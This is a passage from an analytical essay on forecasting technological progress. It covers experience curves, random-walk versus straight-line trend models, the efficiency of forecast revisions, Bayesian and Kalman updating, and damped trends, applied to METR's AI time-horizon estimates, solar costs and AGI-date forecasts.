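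*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind because production usually grows exponentially, and when it does, the two laws predict nearly the same costs.

In the data used in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), solar panels became 23% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production. Each doubling took about 2.2 years, so prices fell 11% a year, the same as the trend in prices alone.

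Lafond and colleagues rewrote Wright's law as a random walk, in which each year's change in cost depends on that year's growth in cumulative production. If production grows steadily, the forecast error has the same variance as before, s²(t + t²/m). In hindcasts on 51 technologies, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, even though the researchers gave it the actual future production. A real forecaster would have to predict production as well, and the International Energy Agency's record on solar suggests that such predictions can be badly wrong.

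Wright's law is more useful than Moore's law for asking what would happen if production changed. If cumulative production of solar panels grew by 20% a year instead of its historical 37%, Wright's law would predict that prices fall by about 7% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 11%. The Wright's law prediction assumes that production drives costs down, which the correlation alone doesn't prove.

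*From Sputnik to Starship* uses Wright's law to forecast the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit, now about $3,800. In its central scenario, the cost falls to $300 in 2040, assuming the payload launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year, the average since 2010. The study starts from 2010 because around then costs seem to have begun falling faster with each doubling of payload. A model with a fixed drift or learning rate does not allow for another such break.

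Lafond and colleagues also found positively correlated noise, but used a value of 0.19 instead of 0.63. Over long forecasts, that widens the intervals by 17% instead of 38%. Some correction seems necessary, but its size is uncertain even with data on dozens of technologies.

### Why a straight line looks more certain

Most AI trends, including METR's, are fitted straight lines, and the usual margins of error for such a line assume that each point's distance from it is random and independent of the others. Under that assumption, an AI model far above the line is no evidence that the next one will be above it too. A forecast for ten years ahead therefore includes the error in the line and one year's random deviation, rather than the sum of ten years' deviations.

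The two assumptions give very different results for the same six drones:

| | Random walk | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time (95% interval) | 6 months to 8 years | 9 to 19 months |
| Range three years on | 256 km | 203 km |
| 95% interval for that range | 13 to 5,000 km | 31 to 1,300 km |
| Typical chance revision from one more drone (doublings per year) | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The central forecasts differ because the random walk starts from the latest drone, which is slightly above the fitted line. The intervals differ much more. Doubling the length of the record cuts the uncertainty in the growth rate by about 65% under the straight-line assumption, compared with 29% under the random walk. An analyst who wrongly assumes a straight line will therefore become overconfident and mistake ordinary revisions for changes in the growth rate.

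For technology costs, the evidence favours the random walk, which Farmer and Lafond found more accurate on average, especially for the next few years. The straight-line forecast by Nagy and colleagues shows why, as it predicted that solar costs, which had recently risen above their long-run trend, would drop sharply back to it within a year. The team knew of the random walk but kept the straight line, partly because its errors were more stable.

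AI series are too short to show which assumption fits them better. Most of Farmer and Lafond's cost records, often 15 or 20 years long, were already too short for the standard statistical tests. Fast growth also makes the assumptions harder to tell apart. *Dynamical Parameters* (2026) tested whether the internal workings of AI forecasting models reveal what kind of process produced a series. The stronger the drift in a random walk, the more often the test mistook it for something else, usually a straight-line trend.

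Published AI forecasts can therefore look more certain than they should. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, fits a straight line to METR's time horizons and resamples the AI models 10,000 times to get a range of dates for future milestones. It warns that the range leaves out uncertainty about METR's tasks. Resampling models one at a time also treats their deviations from the line as independent, so the range leaves out chance deviations that accumulate from one model to the next.

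### Chance revisions in METR's series

METR's version 1.1 results give a rough idea of how much its growth estimate could move by chance. Six of the models in the earlier comparison set a new record among those listed, from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. Over those 2.7 years the record rose by 6.5 doublings, an average of 2.4 a year, or one every 151 days. (The fitted line gave 138 days because it also uses the models in between.)

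The record rose very unevenly, barely moving between the two versions of GPT-4 but doubling in the 51 days between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3. After adjusting for the unequal gaps between releases, the noise comes to about 1.4 doublings a year. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also noisier, with yearly noise about three quarters as large as yearly progress. That ratio would give a similar figure here, 1.9 doublings a year, but this is an extrapolation because METR's horizons grow about twice as fast as anything in their data.

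With noise of 1.4, one more year of results would typically move the estimate by 0.43 doublings a year. That could change the estimated doubling time from 151 days to 128 or 185 with no change in the underlying rate. METR's estimates in January and November 2026, 131 and 110 days, differ by about 0.5 doublings a year. Even if METR had used the same tasks both times, a difference that size would have been weak evidence of a speed-up. The calculation doesn't apply to the January revision, which came mostly from remeasuring old models.

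The figure of 1.4 is probably too high because it includes measurement error. If METR overestimated o3's horizon, the step up to o3 would look too large and the next step too small, but later models would be unaffected. This fits the straight line's assumption that chance deviations are temporary. The random walk assumes that they last, as the gains from a better training method do when later models use it too. AI series contain both temporary and lasting deviations, so the right margin probably lies between the margins from the two models. METR's own intervals cover only measurement error.

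### Where both assumptions fail

Neither model was designed for a series made up mostly of record-setters. A record can't fall, so noise can't be equally likely to push the series up or down. An AI that scores high by luck stays the record-holder until a later one beats it, while one that scores low by bad luck may never appear. If this inflates every record by the same proportion, the slope is unaffected. But the inflation has probably grown since late 2025, as METR's measurements of the best AIs became less precise, which would make the trend too steep.

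The choice of which models to test also makes the points less independent than either formula assumes. The online essay *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR adds models mainly when it expects them to advance the frontier, and that the steady exponential then appears "almost tautologically" from the fitting method. That conclusion goes too far, because METR's method for estimating horizons doesn't use release dates, so a year without progress would show up as a flat stretch on the chart. Missing models also affect the estimate, and in May 2026 METR had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

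All the models also take the same test. METR calculates the margin of error for each model separately, but a badly chosen group of one-hour tasks would affect every model whose horizon is near one hour. Several neighbouring points would then be too high or too low together, which could look like a change in the growth rate.

Some shared errors cancel out. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) pointed out that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the horizons themselves. It also argued that errors in the human task times should hardly affect the long-run doubling time, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. METR was less confident about the apparent speed-up in 2025, since most of the longest tasks have no measured human times.

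The length of the window explains the difference. Suppose METR's longest tasks are shorter than they appear, so it overestimated the newest model's horizon by a factor of two, or one doubling. Over the full 10,000-fold range, about 13 doublings, this error would make growth look 8% too fast. But between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.5, the measured horizon rose by only 2.4 doublings. If the true rise was 1.4, the estimated pace for 2025 would be about 70% too high. Testing more models on the same tasks would not reveal the error, because their horizons would be overestimated too.

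## Does the direction of a revision predict the next error?

Forecasters who can predict which way they will next revise a forecast should revise it that way now. An analyst who has just shortened an estimated doubling time and expects to shorten it again next year already thinks the published figure is too long. Economists call a forecast efficient if nothing the forecaster knew at the time, including the forecast's own past revisions, predicts its error. Later revisions tend to go in the same direction when forecasters underreact to new information, and to reverse when they overreact.

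In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) applied the principle to fear of AI. When a company releases a model such as GPT-4, many people who had not worried about AI causing a catastrophe try it and become much more worried. Carlsmith thinks this can make sense if the model was better than they had expected. But if people can foresee how worried a more advanced AI will make them, they should worry accordingly today.

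Suppose someone puts the risk at 5%. They also think a far more capable AI has an even chance of appearing within two years, and they expect that seeing it would raise their estimate to 30%. Even if the estimate would fall to zero without such an AI, it should already be 15% today.

### Revisions that usually go one way

An efficient forecast's next revision must average zero when weighted by probability, but it need not be equally likely to go up or down. Take a technology with a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, so that the average wait is ten years. If it doesn't arrive this year, the expected date moves one year later. If it does, the date moves nine years earlier:

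0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.

Even a forecaster who has made no mistake will probably have to move the date later, and has a 39% chance of doing so nine years in a row.

The rule also applies only to averages, and AI forecasters mostly publish medians. In this example the median wait is seven years. Each year, the median date moves one year later with 90% probability and six years earlier with 10%, so on average it slips by 0.3 years a year. A slow slide towards later dates therefore does not by itself show that someone forecasts badly.

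### Tests on economic forecasts

In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a test of forecast efficiency that doesn't require knowing the outcome. It applies when a forecaster predicts one fixed event, such as inflation in a particular year, and revises the prediction as the year approaches. If the forecasts are efficient, successive revisions should be uncorrelated. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* had used the same idea to examine about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982.

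The event being forecast must stay fixed, because someone who forecasts "the next 12 months" every January forecasts a different year each time. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England study of UK inflation, followed seven fixed events, typically with 23 monthly forecasts for each. Among other things, it tested whether past revisions predicted the forecast errors.

Nordhaus examined forecasts ranging from nuclear generating capacity to the national economy and found that successive revisions usually went in the same direction. The forecasters were correcting their mistakes only gradually. In *News or Noise?*, Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) checked whether the US government's estimates of economic growth had the same fault.

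One explanation for revisions is that an early estimate equals the final figure plus a random measurement error, or "noise", that later data remove. In that case, an unusually high estimate will probably come down. Another explanation is that the early estimate is already the best possible forecast of the final figure. Then only new information, or "news", can change it, and nobody can predict the direction of the revision.

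For the 28 quarters from 1976 to 1982, revisions to estimates of inflation-adjusted growth looked like news. The revisions from the estimate published 15 days after a quarter to the final one were large, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, but the early estimates didn't predict them. The final estimates also varied more from quarter to quarter than the earliest ones, whereas removing noise would have made them vary less. Large revisions can therefore come from a perfectly efficient forecaster.

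The evidence on whether one revision predicts the next was less clear. For each percentage point that the government added to its estimate of inflation-adjusted growth in the first monthly update, it later added another 0.8 points on average. With so few quarters of data, Mankiw and Shapiro could not distinguish that from zero.

METR's horizon estimates for the strongest AIs look more like noise, because readers in March 2026 could already expect any correction to the Claude Opus 4.6 estimate to be downward. METR was reporting the result of a stated method rather than its best guess at the true horizon, so the estimate was not necessarily a mistake. But readers who wanted a best guess should have used a lower figure.

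In the January 2026 remeasurement, seven models had published old and new horizons. The two lowest horizons fell and the others rose. On a scale of doublings, the correlation between the old horizon and its revision was 0.85. This pattern fits neither noise nor news. Noise would have made high horizons fall and low ones rise, and revisions due to news would have been unrelated to the old horizons. The old tasks had apparently understated the differences between AIs. These revisions are closer to one observation than to seven, though, because they all came from one change of tasks.

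### The average forecaster and the individual

Nordhaus compared revisions with each other. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compared revisions with the errors that followed, using forecasts from panels of professionals. Their equation was

outcome − new forecast = constant + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + noise.

Both forecasts are panel averages for the same period. If b is zero, the revision doesn't predict the error. A positive b means underreaction and a negative b means overreaction.

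For US inflation over a year, they found a b of 1.2, meaning that when the average forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation tended to come out another 1.2 points above the new forecast. The panel had made about 45% of the 2.2-point revision it should have made. Across 13 economic variables, b averaged close to 0.7 and was significantly positive for eight. *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* reports the same pattern for average forecasts of inflation and unemployment.

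In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues ran the same regression for individual forecasters as well as for the average forecast. They used 22 series from two surveys, each with about 40 participants at a time.

| Forecast | b for the average forecast | b for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Economic growth before adjusting for inflation | 0.56 | −0.22 |
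| Spending by state and local governments | 0.63 | −0.43 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Ten-year government bond rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |

The average forecast underreacted in 17 of the 22 series, while individual forecasters overreacted in 14. Not all of these results were statistically significant, and individuals clearly underreacted for unemployment and short-term interest rates. But in several series, individuals revised too much while the average forecast moved too little.

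Both can happen when people have different information. Suppose a product's sales will be 8% higher than everyone expected. Each forecaster gets a different, unreliable clue. The clues average 8%, but they are so scattered that a sensible forecaster would move only a quarter of the way towards their own clue. These forecasters overreact by moving three eighths of the way.

The average forecast rises by 3%, which is 5 points too little, because forecasters don't use each other's clues. Each forecaster also overreacts to their own clue. One whose clue pointed to 16% raises the forecast by 6%, although such a clue justifies only 4%.

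This explanation may apply less to AI, where most forecasters see the same model releases and METR chart. If they all had the same information, their average forecast would overreact as much as their individual forecasts. Forecasters should therefore be wary of assuming that a panel's average date for AGI will keep moving in the direction of its last revision just because average inflation forecasts do.

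Economists also disagree about individuals. In 2018 Jeff Fuhrer of the Boston Fed examined surveys of professional forecasters in the US and Europe and of American consumers, and found that individuals significantly underreacted to new information.

Random errors in a reported forecast look like overreaction, because a figure that is accidentally too high makes the revision larger and the next error more negative. Bordalo and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by comparing revisions of the forecast for one quarter with errors in the forecast for another, and still found overreaction.

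Even a real pattern may not last. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* concludes that they do not, because the economy changes unpredictably. A correction based on past errors can therefore be wrong for the next forecast. For example, the rule of adjusting solar forecasts upward was wrong for 2026.

### Three cases for a growth rate

The way an analyst averages the data can make the errors in growth estimates predictable, even when nobody is biased. In a random walk with drift, for example, each year's step is the drift plus a surprise of variance s². The analyst uses the estimated drift to forecast the next step, and the error is that step minus the estimate.

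Suppose first that the drift is constant and the analyst averages all n steps so far. Let A(n) be the average of the first n surprises. The latest revision is A(n) − A(n−1), and the next error is a new surprise minus A(n). The new surprise is unrelated to the old ones, so

covariance of revision and next error = −[variance of A(n) − covariance of A(n) and A(n−1)] = −(s²/n − s²/n) = 0.

The two averages share n − 1 surprises, each weighted 1/n in one average and 1/(n − 1) in the other, so their covariance is s²/n. The direction of the last revision therefore doesn't help predict the error.

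Now suppose that the drift itself rises by a every year, and the analyst still averages the whole record. The average lags behind, because it describes growth around the middle of the record. Leaving out the random surprises,

revision = a/2, next error = a(n + 1)/2.

The revision and the next error are both positive, so the analyst keeps revising upward but still forecasts too little growth. If the drift increases each year by 0.1 doublings per year, then after ten steps the revision is 0.05 and the next error is 0.55, so repeating the last revision would correct only an eleventh of the error. It would be more useful to estimate how far the average has fallen behind the current drift.

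If the drift rises by the same amount every year, the revision within one series is constant while the error keeps growing. The positive correlation between revisions and next errors then appears only across technologies whose growth is speeding up at different rates. If the drift instead changes each year by a random, permanent amount with variance q², the covariance between the revision and the next error is also positive within a series, and it approaches q²/3 as the record lengthens.

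Interest rate forecasts are a real example of such a lag. Rates fell over most of the period that Bordalo and colleagues studied, and forecasters adjusted only partly to the trend. The average forecasts were 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points too high.

The opposite happens when the drift is constant but the analyst uses only the latest w steps. Each year a new step enters the window and the oldest leaves, so the revision is the new surprise minus the departing one, divided by w. The new surprise also raises the estimate that the analyst subtracts from the next outcome. It is the only surprise that the revision and the next error share, which gives

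covariance = −s²/w².

The revision has a variance of 2s²/w², so the best prediction of the next error is minus half the revision, whatever the length of the window. With a two-step window, the drone estimate rose from 0.5 doublings a year in year 4 to 1.5 in year 5. The next step was one doubling, so the new estimate was too high by 0.5, half the increase. This matches the formula exactly, but a single case could easily have differed from it.

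This overreaction is hard to detect. With a three-step window, the correlation between revision and error is only −0.2. Detecting a correlation that weak with ordinary statistical confidence takes nearly 100 revisions, far more than any technology trend has had.

Real series mix these cases. Farmer and Lafond found correlated noise, which makes a long-window estimate underreact somewhat to the latest step even when the drift is constant. Measurement error in the newest point has the opposite effect.

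METR's estimates show how much the window matters. In January 2026 METR revised its estimate of the rate since 2023 from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8, and its estimate of the rate since 2024 from 3.4 to 4.1. In November it reported 3.3. Judged against that figure, the first revision was too small and the second was in the wrong direction. This is only an illustration, because the November tasks were different. But a reader can't conclude that METR "underreacts" or "overreacts" without saying which trend they mean.

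### Revisions in the six series

The table counts only revisions of roughly the same quantity, over roughly the same period.

| Series | Comparable revisions | Directions | Reversals | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | 3 | Faster twice, then slightly slower | 1 | New models, remeasurement, corrected curve |
| Training compute | 2, for different groups of models | Slightly slower; unchanged | – | More models in the data |
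| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | Slower | – | Different method |
| Moore's law | 3 | Slower each time | 0 | Sources of growth running out |
| IEA solar forecasts | About 20 | Up for nearly two decades, then down | 1 | Assumption of flat additions, then policy changes |
| Kokotajlo's median date for AGI | 8 | Earlier three times, later four times, earlier once | 2 | New evidence and changed judgement |

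Some of these counts are generous. Moore's law covered different kinds of chips in different decades, and the agency's recent cuts came in a different publication from most of its increases. Kokotajlo's early entries used different milestones.

Solar is the only series with strong evidence of underreaction, and that evidence comes more from its outcomes and the agency's method than from the number of revisions in the same direction. The 20 revisions in the same direction were not independent, because the agency kept assuming flat additions. If each had been an independent coin toss, a run like this would occur by chance in about one in 500,000 series.

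Moore's law offers weaker support, because three revisions will all go in the same direction by chance one time in four. But the cuts of 1975 and 2015 did not go far enough. Moore's 1975 forecast was still too high for 1985, and Intel slowed its estimate again after 2015.

Kokotajlo's dates show no clear pattern. His eight revisions could have reversed direction seven times and did so twice. If a coin flip decided the direction of each revision, there would be two or fewer reversals 23% of the time. Lifland's dates also reversed twice, but the two forecasters work together and respond to the same events, so his dates add little evidence.

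BloombergNEF's forecasts of solar additions in 2026 come closest to the case Nordhaus had in mind, in which one forecaster repeatedly predicts one fixed event. BloombergNEF cut its forecast in October and again in November, which looks like underreaction, but this is only one pair of revisions.

Short runs are easy to overinterpret. Four revisions all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. With six unrelated series of four revisions each, the chance that at least one does so is 55%, so someone looking for a series that is always revised in the same direction would probably find one.

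Changed definitions make the problem worse. METR's best-known doubling times, in order of publication, are seven months, 165 days, 131 days and 110 days. The first drop mostly reflects a later starting year, and the last two involved new tasks, but together they look like three accelerations in a row. Mixing definitions can also create false reversals. Including the popular 18-month version of Moore's law in its revision history would make the trend seem to speed up after 1975 and slow down again by 2015.

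Statisticians usually deal with short records by pooling them. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) showed how to pool forecasts of several events for a more powerful test when forecasts are few. That works for one forecaster predicting inflation for many years. Pooling these six series would be much less informative, because solar's underreaction could cancel out overreaction elsewhere and leave an average that describes none of them. The AI series also depend on many of the same models.

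### How much movement is too much

A forecaster who keeps changing direction can look erratic but still be rational. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, offer a way to judge this from the size of the changes. For a probability p, they measure uncertainty as p(1 − p) and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. People who update correctly should, on average, become more certain as they change their minds, with movement equal to the fall in uncertainty.

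The chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.19. If the first toss is a head, the probability goes to 50% and then to zero or 100%, for a total movement (the sum of the squared changes) of 0.31. If the first toss is a tail, the probability falls to zero and stays there, a movement of 0.06. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.19, the same as the initial uncertainty.

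In a 2019 draft, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events. The volunteers' probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Careless reporting could not easily explain this, since it would have required random errors of about 13 percentage points in a forecast of 50%. Volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to make excessive revisions in the second. Prices in a large sports betting market moved only about 5% too much, and most of that excess disappeared when the researchers left out very small trades.

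Growth rates and arrival dates are harder to judge than probabilities because they have no natural scale. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of point forecasts, however volatile, could be the likely result of correct updating in some situation. Testing them therefore requires the forecaster's stated uncertainty. On average, the sum of squared revisions should equal the fall in the forecast's variance, and so should not exceed the initial variance.

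By this standard, METR's January revision was large. The old 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023, 129 to 211 days, corresponds to a variance of about 0.08 when growth is measured in doublings a year. The revision raised the estimate by 0.57 doublings a year, or 0.33 when squared. That is about four times the expected sum of the squares of all future revisions. A revision this large would happen roughly one time in twenty if the interval were right, so it is modest evidence that the interval was too narrow.

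Kokotajlo revised his AGI date four times between April 2025 and April 2026, and the squares of those changes, in years, add up to about 5. In May 2025 the AI 2027 team's model gave an 80% range of 2026 to 2052 for a superhuman coder, an easier milestone than AGI. If we treat that range as coming from a normal distribution, the variance is about 100, which makes his revisions look small. The comparison is rough, since the real distribution is lopsided and the published dates are medians. Still, someone that uncertain could move the date back and forth by a year or two many times without overreacting.

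The strength of the evidence may matter as much as the person judging it. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. This pattern appeared in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A single new AI on METR's chart is usually weak evidence about the growth rate, because luck and measurement error can explain much of its distance from the trend. By contrast, the gap between actual and projected solar capacity in 2015 was strong evidence against the International Energy Agency's method, yet the agency kept using it.

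## How to update on a revision

How much a forecaster should update after a revision depends on why the estimate changed and how precise the new figure is compared with what the forecaster already knew. METR's January 2026 revision is a good example because METR published old and new doubling times for the same period, with margins of error for both.

### Start with the cause

Each cause of a revision calls for a different response:

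| Cause | Response |
|---|---|
| New data | Weigh the new estimate against the old belief |
| Remeasurement | Replace the old figures, including the forecast's starting point |
| Estimation window | Refit the old data over the new window, and count only the difference that remains |
| Statistical model | Move if the new model predicts unseen data better |
| Definition | Find out how the old and new measures relate before comparing them |

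The January revision was mostly remeasurement, so it added no information about AI models released in 2026. Forecasters should still take it seriously, because past growth is usually the best available guide to future growth.

Remeasurement also moves the starting point of a forecast. METR raised its estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon by 0.15 doublings, or about three weeks of progress. Someone who adopts the new growth rate but keeps the old starting point will date every later milestone about three weeks too late.

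The next step is to convert everything to doublings per year and check the windows:

| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.86 |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 2.21 |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days (107 to 161) | 2.79 (2.27 to 3.41) |

The first and last rows differ by 0.93 doublings a year. More than a third of that difference comes from the later start date, and only the remaining 0.58 was new in January.

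### Weigh the old belief against the new estimate

Suppose that before January a forecaster expected 1.9 doublings a year, close to the trend since 2019, with a standard deviation of 0.4. These illustrative numbers give a 95% range of 1.1 to 2.7, which allows for some speed-up since 2023. METR's 95% interval for the new estimate is 1.14 doublings a year wide. Such an interval normally spans 3.92 standard deviations, so the new estimate has a standard deviation of 0.292.

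The usual method weights each figure by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. This gives

weight on the new estimate = 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.292²) = 0.65

new belief = 1.9 + 0.65 × (2.79 − 1.9) = 2.48 doublings a year.

The forecaster's doubling time falls from 192 days to 147. Measured in doublings per year, the estimate moves about two thirds of the way to METR's figure. The standard deviation falls from 0.4 to 0.24 because the new estimate combines two sources of evidence.

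The result depends heavily on how sure the forecaster was at the start. With an initial standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.4, the new estimate would get a weight of 32%, and the doubling time would be 167 days. It helps to write down the standard deviation before reading the new estimate, because forecasters can easily misremember afterwards how sure they were, in either direction.

A forecaster who had simply adopted METR's estimate of 165 days, and had no view about the longer trend, should move most of the way to 131. Version 1.1 replaced faulty tasks and added long ones, so there is little reason to still give the old estimate separate weight. The main reasons not to move all the way are that METR re-tested fewer than half of its models and that the new tasks may measure something slightly different.

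A forecaster who settles on 2.48 doublings a year should expect METR's next estimate to be about 2.5, not 2.8, if it uses entirely new tasks. If that seems too low, the forecaster hasn't updated enough.

### Evidence that counts twice

The calculation so far treats METR's new figure as independent of the old belief, but the two share evidence. The trend since 2019 includes many of the same recent AI models, and 102 of the tasks in version 1.1 came unchanged from version 1.0. If half of the evidence behind the new estimate had already shaped the forecaster's belief, a simple precaution is to count only the other half, which doubles the variance of the new estimate and cuts its weight from 65% to 48%. The belief then rises to 2.33 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 157 days.

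Overlap doesn't always justify a smaller update. If half of the evidence was unchanged and implied 2.21 doublings a year, the other half must have implied about 3.37 for the average to reach 2.79. Giving that new half a weight of 48% produces 2.61 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 140 days.

The larger move makes sense if the new tasks measure the same ability more accurately. The smaller move is safer if they measure a slightly different ability, as METR thinks likely, or if a few odd results caused the change. It seems wiser here, because two old GPT-4 models account for about three quarters of the January steepening. Either way, the overlap leaves the forecaster less certain, with a standard deviation of 0.29 instead of 0.24.

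The next table starts from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes and extends each belief for one year:

| Belief | Doublings per year | Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the revision | 1.90 | 192 days | 20 hours |
| Half weight for overlap | 2.33 | 157 days | 27 hours |
| Full weight | 2.48 | 147 days | 30 hours |
| New half of the evidence only | 2.61 | 140 days | 33 hours |
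| METR's estimate adopted whole | 2.79 | 131 days | 37 hours |

The three compromises differ by less than 0.3 doublings after a year. Judging by how unevenly METR's record has risen, luck alone could move a year's progress by up to about 1.4 doublings. So exactly how a forecaster treats the overlap hardly matters for a one-year forecast, as long as they update.

METR's November estimate was a doubling time of 110 days, or 3.32 doublings a year, a faster rate than any of these. If its margin of error was as wide as January's, it was 2.2 standard deviations from the full-weight forecast of 2.48, a gap that chance would produce about one time in 40. The harder tasks may explain the gap. If they don't, either the growth rate had changed or the forecaster's margins were too narrow.

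### Letting the growth rate change

Precision weighting assumes that the true growth rate is fixed, so each new estimate gets less weight than the last. If METR published a series of independent estimates as precise as January's, the forecaster would give the first a weight of 65%, the second 40% and the third 28%. After about ten, a new estimate would barely change the forecast, even if growth had really accelerated.

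A Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track moving objects, avoids this. Before looking at a new estimate, the forecaster becomes a little less sure of the old one, because the true rate may have moved in the meantime. The weight on the new estimate, called the gain, is then

gain = (v + q²) / (v + q² + r²),

where v is the variance of the current belief, q is the typical change in the true rate since the last estimate, and r is the standard deviation of the error in the new estimate. The forecaster moves by the gain times the gap between the new estimate and the old belief, and then multiplies the enlarged variance, v + q², by one minus the gain.

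When q is zero, this is ordinary precision weighting. Otherwise the gain stops falling at a level that depends only on how q compares with r:

| q divided by r | Long-run gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.83 |

Suppose the forecaster who reached 2.48 doublings a year in January treats the November figure as comparable and equally precise. If the true rate can't change, the gain is 0.40 and the new belief is 2.81 doublings a year, a doubling time of 130 days. If the rate typically changes by 0.3 doublings a year between January and November, the gain is 0.63 and the new belief is 3.01, a doubling time of 121 days.

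Choosing q is hard because a few noisy estimates aren't enough to tell real changes in the rate from measurement errors. Farmer and Lafond found that longer windows gave better forecasts for 53 technologies, which suggests starting with a small q. A known reason for the rate to change can justify a larger q. Moore had one in 1975, when he could see that chip designers were running out of wasted space. METR's evidence that AI is speeding up AI research provides another. It also suggests which way the rate might move, which this simple form of the filter ignores.

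### Break dates chosen from the chart

A Kalman filter suits a growth rate that drifts. If the rate might have changed suddenly, an analyst can instead test for a break by fitting one trend line before a certain date and another after it, then checking whether the two lines fit much better than one. The usual measure of improvement is the F statistic. But the textbook threshold for F is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data, which analysts rarely do.

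Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, measured how much difference this makes. Several economists believed that the growth trend of the American economy had broken at some point since the Second World War, perhaps after the oil shock of 1973. Christiano generated 1,000 artificial histories of the economy, each 158 quarters long and with no break, and ran the test on all of them. For histories that fluctuate around a steady trend, these were the thresholds that would keep false alarms to 5%:

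| How the analyst chose the date | F needed |
|---|---|
| In advance, by the textbook formula | 3.1 |
| In advance, corrected for the short record | 5.5 |
| By picking the date with the largest F | 10.2 |

The largest F in the real data was 6.14, for a break at the start of 1950. The textbook formula gives a 0.3% probability of a value that high arising by chance. After accounting for the search for the best break date, the probability was over 40%. An analyst who picked the best date and used the textbook threshold would have found a "significant" break in 98% of the artificial histories, none of which had one. Correcting only for the short record would still have produced false positives in 65% to 72% of histories, depending on the model that generated them.

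Even when Christiano searched only dates from 1973 to 1978, the test corrected for the short record gave false alarms 17% to 20% of the time. Researchers also can't fully say how they chose a date. For example, someone may test only 1973, but on the advice of a colleague who had seen the whole chart.

Statisticians have since developed tests that allow for the search. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out how the test statistics behave in large samples when nobody specifies the date beforehand. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts such tests among three innovations that "dramatically altered the face of applied time series econometrics". One common version compares the largest statistic over all dates with the largest expected if there were no break. According to the documentation for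 Stata, a statistics program, this version is much more likely to miss a real break than versions that average over the dates.

AI trends are too short for any of these tests to work well. METR's version 1.1, for example, has only 11 record-setting models. An analyst who tries several start dates and reports the steepest recent slope is also running Christiano's search, usually without correcting for it.

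A better way to test a suspected change in trend is to name its start date and wait for new data. Later models gave a fair test of METR's March 2025 suggestion that horizons had begun to double every three to five months. From Claude Sonnet 3.7, released that February, to Opus 4.5 in November, the horizon in version 1.1 doubled about every 113 days, which is within that range. This doesn't settle the matter, because METR may have overestimated the newest horizon, but it is much better evidence than an equally steep slope found by trying every possible start date.

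### Damped trends

Even when the current growth rate is right, extending it at full strength may be a mistake. A damped trend assumes that growth gradually slows. If the present rate is g doublings a year and φ is a number between zero and one, then

total growth over t years = g × (φ + φ² + … + φ^t).

With a φ of 0.9, growth is 90% of the present rate next year and 81% the year after. Total future growth never exceeds nine years of growth at the present rate.

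Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested this idea on 1,001 series from a forecasting competition, mostly company sales, industry sales and economic statistics. They hid the last part of each series, chose φ from the rest, and forecast the hidden values. They also chose the gains from the data, so that each forecast error moved both the level and the trend by a fixed share of the error, much as a Kalman filter does once its gain has settled. These were the average percentage errors:

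| Periods ahead | Full trend | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 17.9% |
| 12 | 19.9% | 16.7% |
| 18 | 24.8% | 21.7% |
| All horizons | 18.1% | 16.2% |

Damping the trend made little difference to forecasts for the next period and more to those for distant periods, where a full trend tended to overshoot. The benefit came mainly from quarterly and monthly series with erratic trends. In a smaller sample, most of the yearly series had strong trends. The method damped only about a fifth of the yearly series, and its forecasts for them all were about as accurate as those from a full trend.

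Later work supports damping as a default. *Exponential smoothing*, a review of the field, found it "still difficult to beat" a damped trend applied to every series. According to *Why the damped trend works*, attempts to pick a separate method for each series had not improved accuracy. But these results mostly concern business and economic data, and probably few of those series grew as steadily as chips or solar panels.

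Applying the same φ of 0.9 to one forecast for each of those technologies shows what damping can gain and lose:

| Forecast | Full trend | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|
| Components on a chip in 1985, from the 1959–1975 trend | 10 times too high | 30% too low |
| World solar capacity in 2025, from the 2015–2020 trend | 5% too low | 30% too low |

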